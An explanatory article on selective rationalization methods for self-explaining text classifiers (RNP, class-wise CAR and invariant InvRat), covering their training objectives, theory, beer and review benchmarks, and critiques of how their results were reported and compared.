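# Selective Rationalization at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab: Class-wise and Invariant Methods

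## How a model learns to select the text that justifies its prediction

Selective rationalization produces text classifiers that supply their own explanations. The model first selects a short part of its input, called the rationale, and then predicts a label from that part alone. Readers can see why the model predicted a label by reading the rationale, because the network that made the prediction received no other words. Many other methods are post-hoc, meaning they estimate which parts of the input mattered to a model that has already been trained.

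Much of the research uses beer reviews. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes an example review of a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer. The reviewer describes a clear golden color and a whitish head, then a smell with "tons of earthy aromas, grass and some lemon peel", then "lactic sourness" on the palate, and ends with an overall verdict. Appearance, aroma and palate each have their own score, and the aroma score is positive. A model that predicts the aroma score should select the passage about earth, grass and lemon peel as its rationale and leave out the color and sourness, which belong to other scores.

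*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), from MIT's computer science laboratory, described the original design, which later papers abbreviate as RNP. Tommi Jaakkola continued the work with Shiyu Chang and Yang Zhang of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Mo Yu of IBM Research. Their first paper in the series, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019), examined failures of RNP. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, presented at NeurIPS in December 2019, introduced class-wise rationalization (CAR), which finds evidence for each possible label. Invariant rationalization (InvRat), which looks for text whose link to the label holds across different groups of examples, appeared at ICML in July 2020. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) examined why training gets stuck. In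 April 2026, MIT and IBM launched the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab as the successor to the Watson AI Lab, which dates from 2017 (Sazinsky, 2026, *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*). The new lab lists its fields as AI, algorithms and quantum computing (*Inside the lab*).

### The generator and the predictor

RNP consists of two neural networks, a generator and a predictor. The generator reads the whole review forwards and backwards and gives every word a probability of selection. A random draw turns each probability into a one or a zero, and these digits form the mask. The model then multiplies each word's vector (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) by the word's digit, which leaves the vectors of selected words unchanged and turns all the others into zeros. The predictor, which Lei and colleagues call the encoder, receives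 only this masked text and outputs a score.

Suppose the target is the aroma score of the gueuze. Early in training the selection is close to random, so the predictor may receive "whitish" and "oak" and predict the score poorly. Training then adjusts the predictor to do better with the words it received, and adjusts the generator to make masks with small errors more probable. Over thousands of reviews, words about smell predict the aroma score well, so the generator becomes more likely to select them.

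The generator learns only from the scores the reviewers had already supplied, without being shown which words a person would have chosen. Lei and colleagues measured the error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. The later papers mostly divide the reviews into positive and negative and use cross-entropy, a standard classification loss.

The generator is hard to train because it makes a yes-or-no choice about each word. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the error. But a small rise in the generator's score for "lemon" usually doesn't change whether the word is selected, so the error stays the same. When the score rises enough for the word to be selected, the error jumps. Averaging over every possible mask would make the error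 change smoothly, but a review of 145 words, about the average length, has 2¹⁴⁵ masks, which is more than 10⁴³.

Lei and colleagues got around this by sampling. They drew a few masks for each review, computed the cost of each, and used the identity

∇ E[cost(m)] = E[cost(m) · ∇ log p(m | x)]

where m is a mask, x is the text and p(m | x) is the probability that the generator gives to that mask. In practice this means lowering the probability of expensive masks by more than that of cheap ones. The approach comes from reinforcement learning, where it goes by the name REINFORCE. It needs nothing from the cost except its value, but with only a few samples the estimates are noisy.

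For CAR and InvRat, Chang and colleagues used the straight-through technique instead. In the forward pass, the predictor receives a mask of ones and zeros. When computing gradients, the procedure skips the rounding step and treats the mask as if it were the smooth score underneath. The resulting gradient is approximate but good enough for training. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, chose the Gumbel trick for faster and more stable training. It adds random noise to the scores and replaces the hard draw with a smooth approximation. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* that the Gumbel trick had become the usual choice in the field by 2025.

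### What makes one rationale better than another

Behind the training procedure stands a criterion from information theory, maximum mutual information (MMI). Write X for the text, Y for the label and Z for the masked text. The best mask is the one that solves

max I(Y; Z), with Z = m ⊙ X and m ∈ S

Here ⊙ multiplies word by word, and S is the set of masks that are short and unbroken enough. The mutual information I(Y; Z) measures how much information the selected words provide about the label. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the selected words are known.

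With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, H(Y) is 1 bit. Suppose the phrase about earth and lemon peel points to the correct label 90% of the time, for positive and negative reviews alike. Then about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the phrase provides about 0.53 bits of information about the label. Since H(Y) depends only on the data, maximizing I(Y; Z) is equivalent to minimizing H(Y|Z).

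Nobody can compute H(Y|Z) directly, because it depends on the true probability of the label given each possible selection. Training can compute the cross-entropy, which penalizes the predictor according to how little probability it gave to the correct label. Liu and colleagues split this quantity in two:

cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + D(P ‖ P̂)

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the true probabilities P and the predictor's probabilities P̂. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. In the example, a predictor that gives the indicated label its correct probability of 90% has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits. If it gives 80% instead, the cross-entropy is 0.52 bits, and the extra 0.05 is the mismatch. As the predictor improves, the mismatch shrinks toward zero. The generator can then lower the cross-entropy only by finding words that leave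 less uncertainty about the label, which is what MMI requires.

The approximation is only as good as the predictor, which learns only from the selections it receives. When Liu and colleagues trained RNP to predict appearance scores, after about 100 passes through the data the selection changed by roughly two words from one training step to the next. A better phrase that the generator seldom selects can then produce a larger error than the current one, because the predictor has had little training on it.

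Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking Free from MMI* that MMI also gives diminishing returns. If a review contains both "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much", either phrase is enough to predict the label. A generator that has found one gains almost nothing by adding the other, so it has little incentive to find all the evidence. The paper nonetheless describes MMI as the most widely used criterion for extracting rationales.

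Without a limit on length, the whole review would always be an optimal rationale, since extra words cannot reduce the information about the label. Lei and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the prediction error:

Ω(m) = λ₁ Σ mₜ + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term enforces sparsity by counting the selected words. The λ₂ term enforces continuity by counting the places where the mask switches between zero and one. Ten consecutive words in the middle of a review cause two switches, while ten scattered words cause twenty. The researcher sets the two weights.

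For CAR, Chang and colleagues penalized the distance between the selected share of the text and a target share, such as 10%, instead of the word count. This penalizes selections that are too short as well as those that are too long. For the beer reviews in the InvRat paper, they replaced the penalties with a fixed length. The generator scores every position, and the model selects one block of 10, 20 or 30 words that starts at the highest-scoring position.

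### The beer reviews and how researchers score a rationale

The reviews, about 1.5 million in all, come from users of the website BeerAdvocate, who rated each beer's appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall quality from zero to five stars. Lei and colleagues rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1. The correlation between two ratings averages 63.5%, and between taste and the overall score it reaches 79.1%. A model could therefore predict the gueuze's aroma score quite well from the sentence about its palate.

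To reduce the correlation between ratings, Lei and colleagues predicted each rating from the other four with a simple linear regression and kept the reviews where that prediction did worst. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They excluded taste because its correlation with the overall score was still above 50%.

The dataset also records which aspects each sentence covers in 994 of the reviews. Researchers keep these annotations out of training and use them to check the rationales. The annotations are a rough standard because they mark what a sentence is about, not which words in it justify the score. A model that selects only "smell: lots of" from the gueuze review therefore gets full credit for every word. The annotated reviews are also overwhelmingly favorable. In the version that Chang and colleagues used for CAR, 923 had a positive appearance label and 13 had a negative one,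 so the results provide little evidence of how well these models explain a bad score.

Precision is the share of the selected words that people marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the model selected. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Take a review in which people marked 18 words:

| Words selected | Of these, marked by people | Precision | Recall | F1 |
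|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

A model that selects 10 words can find at most 10 of the 18, so its recall cannot exceed 0.56 and its F1 cannot exceed 0.71, even if every word it selects is correct. The model in the last row selects five wrong words and still has a higher F1. F1 scores at different selection lengths are therefore not comparable, and a table of them is hard to interpret unless it also gives the lengths.

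Lei and colleagues reported only precision, which does not measure how much of the relevant text the model missed. RNP reached 96.3% for appearance with 14% of the words selected, and 95.1% for aroma and 80.2% for palate with 7% selected. A comparison model based on attention, which gives words different weights instead of removing any, scored lower at similar lengths, with 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%.

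In 2019, Yu and colleagues measured precision with 10% of the text selected and recall with 20%, because people mark about 18% of the words in the appearance task. With positive and negative labels as the target, RNP had a precision of 86.1% and a recall of 80.0%, compared with 17.8% and 19.8% for random selection. With the original numerical scores as the target, their version of RNP had a precision of 90.1%, which suggests that coarser labels give the generator less to learn from.

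### Faithful, plausible and degenerate rationales

Agreement with human annotations shows that a rationale is plausible (people find it convincing), but not that it is faithful (it reflects what the model used). If a model bases its aroma score on "lactic sourness" and presents those words as its rationale, the explanation is faithful but implausible. If a post-hoc method highlights the lemon peel for that same model, people may find the explanation convincing even though the model based its score on other words.

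RNP's claim to faithfulness depends on the mask, which hides the unselected words from the predictor. Those words therefore cannot affect how the predictor uses the rationale. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this guarantee "certification of exclusion." Attention gives no such guarantee, because a word with a low weight can still change the prediction.

The guarantee covers the predictor but not the generator, which reads the whole text. Both networks are trained to make the prediction accurate, so the generator can work out the label itself and pass it to the predictor in code, a failure known as degeneration. Chang and colleagues give the example of a generator that selects a single comma whenever the label is negative and a full stop whenever it is positive. The predictor learns the code and is almost always right. The rationale is as short and continuous as possible, but a reader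 learns nothing about the beer from it.

Yu and colleagues looked for degeneration in RNP. They trained the model on the appearance comments alone, with penalties for selecting more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. The generator tended to select colors. From a positive comment on a dark beer with "a huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected "dark-brown/black color". Most appearance comments start with the color, so the generator could use some colors to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one, much as it might use commas and full stops. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full comment. Yu and colleagues treat the pattern as a clue to degeneration, but it is not conclusive, since drinkers may well prefer some colors to others. It is also harder to spot than stray punctuation, because a color looks like a good reason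 for an appearance score.

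## Finding the evidence for each possible label

A single review can both praise and criticize a beer. RNP makes one selection per review, and its MMI criterion doesn't separate the two kinds of evidence. Suppose "watery" appears in 60% of negative reviews and 20% of positive ones, and the percentages are reversed for "creamy". If half the reviews are positive and half negative, each word provides about 0.12 bits of information about the label. The two words therefore score equally under MMI, and a rationale may contain both.

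Class-wise rationalization takes a candidate label as an extra input and selects text that supports it, whether or not that label is correct. Chang and colleagues call a rationale factual if it supports the true label and counterfactual if it supports another one. In a beer review with a positive appearance label, CAR's factual rationale is "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention". Its counterfactual rationale is "really light body like water", which is negative but describes how the beer feels in the mouth, not how it looks.

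### The game for negative evidence

CAR trains its networks in one game per label. In the game for class 0 (negative reviews), both generators select negative evidence, the factual generator from negative reviews and the counterfactual generator from positive ones. A discriminator receives only the selected words and estimates the probability that they came from the factual generator.

Write Z_f and Z_c for the factual and counterfactual rationales and d₀ for the discriminator's estimate. The discriminator minimizes a cross-entropy loss:

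−p(Y=0) E[log d₀(Z_f) | Y=0] − p(Y=1) E[log(1 − d₀(Z_c)) | Y=1]

The factual generator maximizes E[d₀(Z_f) | Y=0] and the counterfactual generator maximizes E[d₀(Z_c) | Y=1], both within limits on length and continuity. Chang and colleagues used these objectives in their experiments. The general form first applies an increasing function to d₀. With suitable logarithms, it becomes the objective of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them, but Chang and colleagues found other functions more stable in training.

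Both generators are thus trained to get a high estimate from the discriminator. A high estimate is correct for a negative review, so the factual generator and the discriminator cooperate, but it is a mistake for a positive review, so the counterfactual generator works against them both. The game for class 1 is the same with the labels swapped.

### Why the game favors real evidence

Chang and colleagues proved a theorem about this game for a simplified "bag of words", in which a review is just a set of words without any order. If the factual generator selects "watery" wherever it appears, the word is in 60% of factual rationales. The counterfactual generator would do best to match that rate, because the discriminator could then learn nothing from the word. But it can select only words that are in the text, and "watery" is in just 20% of positive reviews. Its best rate for any word is

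min(rate in factual rationales, rate in positive reviews)

With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the best discriminator gives a rationale containing "watery" a 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% probability of being factual. Without the word, the probability is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33%. The factual generator's average score is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.58. The counterfactual generator can easily match a comma that appears in 90% of both kinds of review, so the discriminator does no better than chance and the score stays at 0.50.

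| What the factual generator selects | In factual rationales | In counterfactual rationales | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "watery", wherever it appears | 60% | 20% | 0.58 |
| "watery", two times out of three | 40% | 20% | 0.52 |
| "watery", one time out of three | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| "creamy", wherever it appears | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| a comma, wherever it appears | 90% | 90% | 0.50 |

The returns on "watery" increase: going from 20% to 40% adds about 0.02, and going from 40% to 60% adds about 0.06. A generator with a limited number of words should therefore pick a few strong ones and select them every time. In the proof, at most one word ends up selected only some of the time. The theorem also gives the best set of words I, which maximizes

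E[h(p(X_I | Y=0) / p(X_I)) | Y=0]

where X_I records which of those words a review contains and h is the increasing function from the general objective. The set may include only words that are more common in negative reviews, which rules out "creamy". If h is the logarithm, this quantity is the class-0 part of the mutual information that MMI maximizes.

Chang and colleagues conclude from this analysis that CAR will not suffer from degeneration, since the counterfactual generator can copy any code made of punctuation. The theorem assumes that words occur independently of one another once the label is known, and that the generator selects each word independently. The first assumption fails in real reviews, where "not" changes the meaning of "bad". The second fails for CAR's generators, which read the whole text in order and can signal the label through the position of the words they select.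 The copying argument still has some force against positional codes, because every review has a first word that either generator could select. But it works only if the counterfactual generator learns to copy the code, and the theorem describes the best strategies without showing that training finds them.

### One network in two modes

In practice, the factual and counterfactual generators for each label share one network. Chang and colleagues attach the review's true label to every word vector, and this input determines which of the two generators the network acts as. The discriminators for the two labels also share a network, which takes the candidate label as an input. The six players in the two games therefore use only three networks.

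One NeurIPS reviewer of Chang and colleagues' paper objected that this turns a three-player game into a two-player one, with a generator and a discriminator, and that the paper should have said so and simplified its formulation. The researchers replied that there are still two generator players per label, because the network receives the true label and has a different objective in each mode. This is a fair description of the training, though in the experiments the two objectives differ only in which reviews in the data they average over.

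A new review comes without a label, so nothing determines whether each generator should run in factual or counterfactual mode. Chang and colleagues run both in factual mode, with the class-0 generator selecting the negative evidence and the class-1 generator selecting the positive evidence. If the review is in fact positive, the class-0 generator is processing a kind of text that its factual mode never received in training. The theorem justifies this because, at the optimum, both modes follow the same rule. The factual generator selects "watery" in 60% of negative reviews and the counterfactual generator selects it in 20% of positive ones, but both select it wherever it appears. Chang and colleagues prefer the factual mode because it has been trained more on the relevant words. If training stops short of the optimum, the two modes may follow different rules, and the argument no longer holds.

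### Evidence for a label or the reason for a decision

RNP's rationale is the text its predictor used to produce a label. CAR's rationales are less closely tied to any decision, because the user supplies the label and CAR finds text that tends to go with it. A counterfactual rationale can't be the reason for a prediction, because nothing predicted the label it supports. It is closer to a list of cons in a review that was positive overall.

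Later papers differ on whether they report CAR's prediction accuracy. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists none because CAR uses the label as part of its input. *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) lists an accuracy of 73.6% on electronics reviews, compared with 75.5% for RNP.

To explain an existing classifier, Chang and colleagues suggest training CAR on the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. CAR would then find text associated with those predictions. This text could be useful, but the classifier might have relied on other words. They report no experiments with this use of CAR.

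The post-hoc method that Chang and colleagues compared with CAR does aim to explain a particular classifier. They trained a predictor on full reviews, froze it, and trained one generator per label to select the words that most raised the predictor's score for that label. Agreement with human annotations measures plausibility, not faithfulness, so it is a better test of CAR's aim than of the post-hoc method's.

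### Results on Amazon, beer and hotel reviews

The Amazon reviews of books and electronics are the only ones in the paper with annotations for both kinds of evidence. Chang and colleagues looked for reviews with the headings "pros:" and "cons:" and treated the first 100 tokens after each heading as the correct evidence. This gave them 100 annotated book reviews and 312 annotated electronics reviews. For training they used reviews with two or four stars, which are more likely to be mixed than those with one or five.

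| Evidence and method | Books: selected | Precision | F1 | Electronics: selected | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, RNP | 18.6% | 55.1 | 29.5 | 20.7% | 49.7 | 31.3 |
| Factual, post-hoc | 20.2% | 64.5 | 39.8 | 18.6% | 64.1 | 38.8 |
| Factual, CAR | 20.9% | 68.7 | 43.6 | 21.2% | 70.0 | 46.4 |
| Counterfactual, post-hoc | 27.9% | 70.2 | 47.4 | 15.3% | 72.6 | 30.7 |
| Counterfactual, CAR | 15.2% | 72.2 | 31.5 | 10.2% | 76.4 | 23.1 |

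CAR was best at finding factual evidence in both categories. For counterfactual evidence, it had higher precision than the post-hoc method but a lower F1, largely because it selected less text. Chang and colleagues matched the methods only on the length of their factual rationales, so the counterfactual F1 scores are not a fair comparison.

Antognini and Faltings reran CAR on electronics reviews, with one block of 30 tokens per rationale and only the first 50 tokens after each heading as the annotation. CAR's large lead over RNP did not carry over to this setup. Its factual F1 was 24.2, compared with 23.8 for RNP, and its counterfactual F1 was 32.2. The fixed block may have hurt CAR, since CAR's theorem limits only the average rationale length.

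The beer and hotel reviews have separate scores for several aspects, and their annotations cover factual evidence only. With about 10% of the text selected, the F1 scores were:

| Aspect | RNP | Post-hoc | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer: aroma | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Beer: palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |
| Hotel: location | 48.6 | 31.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel: service | 39.1 | 30.3 | 41.1 |
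| Hotel: cleanliness | 33.0 | 23.3 | 33.9 |

CAR had the best score on five of the six aspects, but it led RNP by at most 3.7 points on those and trailed it by 17.2 on aroma. RNP's average over all six is slightly higher, at 47.0 against 46.3. The scoring also somewhat favored CAR, which produces a rationale for each label and has the true label determine which one counts as factual, whereas RNP has to make its one selection without knowing the label.

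Chang and colleagues suggest that aroma is difficult because people marked whole passages with mixed opinions, while CAR selects only one side and sometimes adds words about other aspects to reach the target length. This can't be the whole explanation, because Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) got an aroma F1 of 54.3 on the same annotations, with slightly more text selected. Their method, described in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, keeps CAR's game and adds training terms that push the classifier to treat a rationale like the full text. Without those terms, the F1 was 50.0 with 12.9% of the text selected and 36.8 with 16.1%, so the basic game seems to be erratic on this aspect.

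Another NeurIPS reviewer asked why RNP did so much worse here than in Lei and colleagues' original paper. Its precision for appearance was 72.0%, compared with 96.3% in 2016. The researchers replied that reducing the scores to positive and negative labels removes information. But Yu and colleagues also used two labels, and RNP's precision in their test was 86.1%, higher than CAR's 76.2% here. Differences in the training data may explain this, but a lead of a few points over RNP means little when RNP's score varies by 14 points between the two-label tests.

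### Can people tell the label from the rationale?

Chang and colleagues also showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rationales from 100 reviews per dataset, with all other words blocked out. For books and electronics, the workers guessed whether the review was positive or negative. For beer and hotels, they also had to name the aspect, so random guessing would succeed one time in six. A counterfactual rationale succeeded if it led the worker to choose the wrong sentiment (and, for beer and hotels, the right aspect).

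| Success rate | RNP, factual | Post-hoc, factual | CAR, factual | Post-hoc, counterfactual | CAR, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 81% | 84% | 91% | 59% | 68% |
| Electronics | 79% | 80% | 88% | 57% | 63% |
| Beer: appearance | 54% | 46% | 59% | 28% | 41% |
| Beer: aroma | 57% | 44% | 42% | 24% | 13% |
| Beer: palate | 50% | 35% | 68% | 25% | 43% |
| Hotel: location | 66% | 55% | 74% | 34% | 41% |
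| Hotel: service | 71% | 76% | 78% | 35% | 36% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 40% | 24% | 52% | 6% | 8% |

The paper's main chart shows higher counterfactual rates for beer than the table above, with 58%, 17% and 51% for CAR. The chart's rates match the appendix's figures for guessing the aspect alone, while the table uses the appendix's figures for getting both parts right.

For hotels, CAR fooled people between 8% and 41% of the time, although the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's summary for general readers, *Class-wise rationalization*, describes "a very high success rate". With cleanliness, CAR led workers to the wrong sentiment 62% of the time, but they identified the aspect only 13% of the time, which suggests that much of the selected text was about something else. Chang and colleagues point out that comments on cleanliness are often short and one-sided, so there may have been no opposing evidence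 to find. CAR cannot leave a label without a rationale even then, because its length penalty pushes it to select something.

Fooling a reader is also a strange measure of a good explanation. According to the workers' instructions, the blocked words might include the "not" in "not bad". A generator that selects only "bad" from that phrase would do well on the test, even though the review doesn't make that criticism.

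The reviewer who had asked about RNP's scores also considered 100 examples too few without strong agreement between workers, and the paper gave no agreement figures. With 100 examples, a success rate of 78% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so CAR's two-point lead on hotel service could easily be chance. Its 18-point lead over RNP on palate is more convincing. Only one worker had judged each example, so the researchers ran the test again and compared the two sets of answers. For CAR's factual rationales, agreement on sentiment was 0.71 for beer, 0.79 for hotels and 0.81 for Amazon. Agreement on the aspect was lower, at 0.58 for beer and 0.64 for hotels, which the researchers attributed to random guessing. They reported that the new success rates were consistent with the old ones.

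### The simpler method missing from the comparison

The NeurIPS reviews of Chang and colleagues' work were positive overall, and the discussion summary called it "a solid paper". But one reviewer asked whether the method needed the adversarial game. RNP could also produce separate pros and cons if it had a generator for each label and kept its ordinary predictor.

The researchers replied that they had tried this and that it quickly degenerated. In their example, the class-0 generator always selects the first word and the class-1 generator always selects the last, so the predictor is right every time. They gave no measurements, and the published paper doesn't include this variant among its baselines. The reviewer was still unconvinced and asked why ordinary classification should encourage such shortcuts more than CAR's task does. One answer, from the theory, is that every network in the simpler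 method benefits from this kind of code, while CAR's counterfactual generator benefits from copying it until it carries no information. Comparing the two methods on the same reviews would have shown how much of CAR's performance comes from that difference.

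## Selecting text whose link to the label holds across environments

CAR sorts evidence by label, but the text it selects can still be about the wrong aspect of the beer. In the gueuze review, the comments on palate and the overall verdict are spurious features for the aroma score, because they correlate with it without being a reason for it. Invariant rationalization (InvRat) tries to exclude such features by comparing environments, which are groups of reviews where the features occur at different rates.

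### Three features that predict equally well

Chang and colleagues explain the problem using three features, each positive or negative: the comment on aroma (X₁), the overall verdict (X₂) and the comment on palate (X₃). The label Y is the aroma score. X₁ causes Y, Y influences X₂, and X₃ depends on both X₁ and X₂.

X₁ is positive half the time. Y agrees with X₁ 90% of the time, and X₂ agrees with Y 90% of the time. X₃ matches the other two features when they agree and takes either value with equal probability when they don't, so it also agrees with Y 90% of the time. Each feature therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about the label, and MMI scores X₁ no higher than the other two.

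In a second environment, such as a brand whose beers smell better, X₁ is positive 60% of the time and all the other rules stay the same.

| Feature that is positive | Probability of a positive label, first environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ (aroma) | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| X₂ (overall verdict) | 0.900 | 0.926 |
| X₃ (palate) | 0.900 | 0.912 |

Positive labels are more common in the second environment, so a favorable verdict is more likely to go with one. The aroma comment already accounts for the change, and its link to the label stays the same. InvRat turns this difference into a constraint on MMI:

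max I(Y; Z), subject to Y ⟂ E | Z

Here Z is the rationale, E is the environment and ⟂ means "is independent of". Once the rationale is known, the environment must provide no further information about the label.

X₂ and X₃ each fail this test on their own, but X₁ and X₂ pass it together. When both are positive, the probability of a positive label is 98.8% in either environment, because only the frequency of X₁ has changed. The pair also provides 0.74 bits of information, compared with 0.53 for X₁ alone, so the constrained criterion would select the verdict along with the aroma comment. A length limit that leaves room for only one feature would prevent this, as would an environment where the link between Y and X₂ changes. If X₂ agreed with Y only 70% of the time there, the probability would drop from 98.8% to 95.5% and the pair would fail the test.

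### A game with two predictors

InvRat enforces the constraint with a generator and two predictors. Both predictors receive the rationale, but only the environment-aware one also receives the environment. If it predicts the label better than the environment-agnostic one, the rationale's link to the label must vary between environments. The generator minimizes

L_i + λh(L_i − L_e)

where L_i is the loss of the environment-agnostic predictor and L_e is the loss of the environment-aware one. The function h is increasing, for example h(t) = t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The generator therefore cooperates with the first predictor and works against the second. With ideal predictors, the gap L_i − L_e is zero exactly when the constraint holds. New reviews need no environment label, because the environment-agnostic predictor makes the final prediction.

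The gap can be very small. If the two environments in the example are equally large, it is about 0.002 bits for X₂. X₂ also predicts slightly better than X₁ when they are pooled, with a loss of 0.467 bits against 0.469. With h(t) = t, the generator's objective favors X₁ only if λ is at least about 1, and ordinary training noise could easily hide the difference.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* that a large λ also causes problems. Spurious features still compete with the real evidence if the penalty is too weak, but a penalty that is too strong outweighs the part of the loss that separates real evidence from meaningless text. Meaningless text such as "into a" incurs no penalty when every environment has the same balance of labels, since neither predictor can learn anything from it.

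### What the worst-case theorem proves

Chang and colleagues also proved a theorem about unfamiliar test environments. An adversary sets how often X₁ is positive and how X₂ and X₃ depend on the other variables, with the aim of making the predictor's loss as large as possible. Write π₁, π₂ and π₃ for these choices. The theorem is that Z = X₁ solves

min over Z of max over π₁, π₂, π₃ of L_test(Z; π₁, π₂, π₃)

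where Z can be any combination of the three features. In the proof, the adversary turns X₂ and X₃ into noise. A predictor that learned to trust them then does no better than one that uses X₁ alone, and often does worse. In the example, a predictor that uses both X₁ and X₂ has a loss of 0.26 bits in the first environment. If X₂ becomes a coin flip, its loss rises to 0.83 bits, while the loss with X₁ alone stays at 0.47.

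The theorem assumes that the link between X₁ and Y never changes, that there is enough training data and that training reaches the best possible solution. Even under these assumptions, it gives a reason to select X₁ but does not guarantee that InvRat will do so. The adversary can choose any environment, whereas InvRat trains on a few known ones and can exclude only features whose link to the label differs among them. In the example, selecting X₁ and X₂ together satisfies the training constraint but has a higher worst-case loss than selecting X₁ alone. The theorem also treats the features as fixed parts of the text, but a generator can create new correlations through its selections. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes this risk even for clean datasets.

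InvRat takes its constraint from invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 to find predictors that are optimal in every environment at once. Liu and colleagues list several problems that researchers have since found with this method. Lin and colleagues (2022) showed that dividing a dataset into environments that eliminate every spurious feature is nearly impossible. Others found that the method tends to overfit and is difficult to apply to large models, and Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) identified risks when the distribution of inputs shifts.

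### Tests on movie and beer reviews

In a first experiment, Chang and colleagues split 25,000 IMDB movie reviews into two environments and inserted commas and full stops as a spurious feature. The punctuation matched the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. In the test reviews, the match fell to 10% and 30%, so the punctuation usually pointed to the wrong label.

| Method | Selected the planted punctuation | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
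|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 78.24% | 78.90% | 72.25% |
| InvRat | 0% | 86.65% | 87.05% |

InvRat clearly succeeded here, but the conditions were favorable. The environments differed in exactly the link that InvRat had to ignore. The researchers also chose the penalty weights and the number of training epochs by accuracy on validation reviews where the punctuation matched the label only half the time, which made it useless for prediction. RNP went through the same selection and still relied on the punctuation, but it has no λ to adjust. Choosing λ would be much harder without validation data free of the shortcut.

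The beer test used correlations that were already in the data. Lei and colleagues had kept the reviews where the other ratings predicted the target rating worst, but for InvRat, Chang and colleagues trained on the reviews where that prediction worked best. They took 5,000 reviews from the quarter with the smallest errors as one environment and 5,000 from the next quarter as the other. The table gives F1 scores against human annotations and includes a three-player version of RNP, which adds a predictor for the unselected words.

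| Aspect | Words selected | RNP | Three-player | InvRat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 29.4 |
| Appearance | 20 | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Appearance | 30 | 29.3 | 14.0 | 60.7 |
| Aroma | 10 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 32.4 |
| Aroma | 20 | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Aroma | 30 | 48.0 | 39.7 | 53.8 |
| Palate | 10 | 21.4 | 10.7 | 24.9 |
| Palate | 20 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |
| Palate | 30 | 24.5 | 28.2 | 33.9 |

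InvRat has the best score in eight of the nine settings and is 0.2 points behind the best in the ninth. Its lead is largest on appearance, where only about 13% of the words RNP selected at the two shorter lengths were in the annotated passages. InvRat's advantage would not have been visible from prediction accuracy, since the three-player model was more accurate on the validation reviews in six of the nine settings even though it usually selected the wrong passages. Mechanical Turk workers asked to guess the aspect from the rationale also did best with InvRat's selections at every length.

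The validation reviews again helped model selection favor rationales that would still work once the correlation weakened, because they came from the half of the data where the ratings were least correlated.

### Does InvRat beat RNP?

Later papers seem to disagree. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, RNP has a higher F1 score than InvRat in all nine beer settings, including 60.0 against 36.2 for appearance with about 10% of the text selected. But of the two methods, they ran only RNP themselves and, according to a footnote, copied InvRat's beer scores from *Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They left InvRat out of their hotel tests, partly because it requires special techniques to divide the data into environments.

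Yue and colleagues report the same 36.2 for InvRat and 23.6 for RNP, and InvRat leads in seven of their nine settings. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023), an earlier paper from Liu's group, copied both numbers. In 2024 the group replaced RNP's score with one from its own run but kept the old score for InvRat.

| F1 for beer appearance | Selected | RNP | InvRat | Origin of the InvRat score |
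|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 10 words | 8.1 | 29.4 | Own run |
| Yue and colleagues | 10% | 23.6 | 36.2 | Own run |
| *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* | 10% | 23.6 | 36.2 | Copied from Yue |
| Liu and colleagues | 10–11% | 60.0 | 36.2 | Copied from Yue |

The 24-point lead for RNP thus compares models from two different research groups, and could reflect better tuning or different training data as easily as a weakness in InvRat. For their own test of InvRat, Yue and colleagues reported that the original data split was unavailable. They trained on 202,385 positive and 12,897 negative appearance reviews, whereas the original environments had equal numbers of each. Their paper does not describe how they built InvRat's environments.

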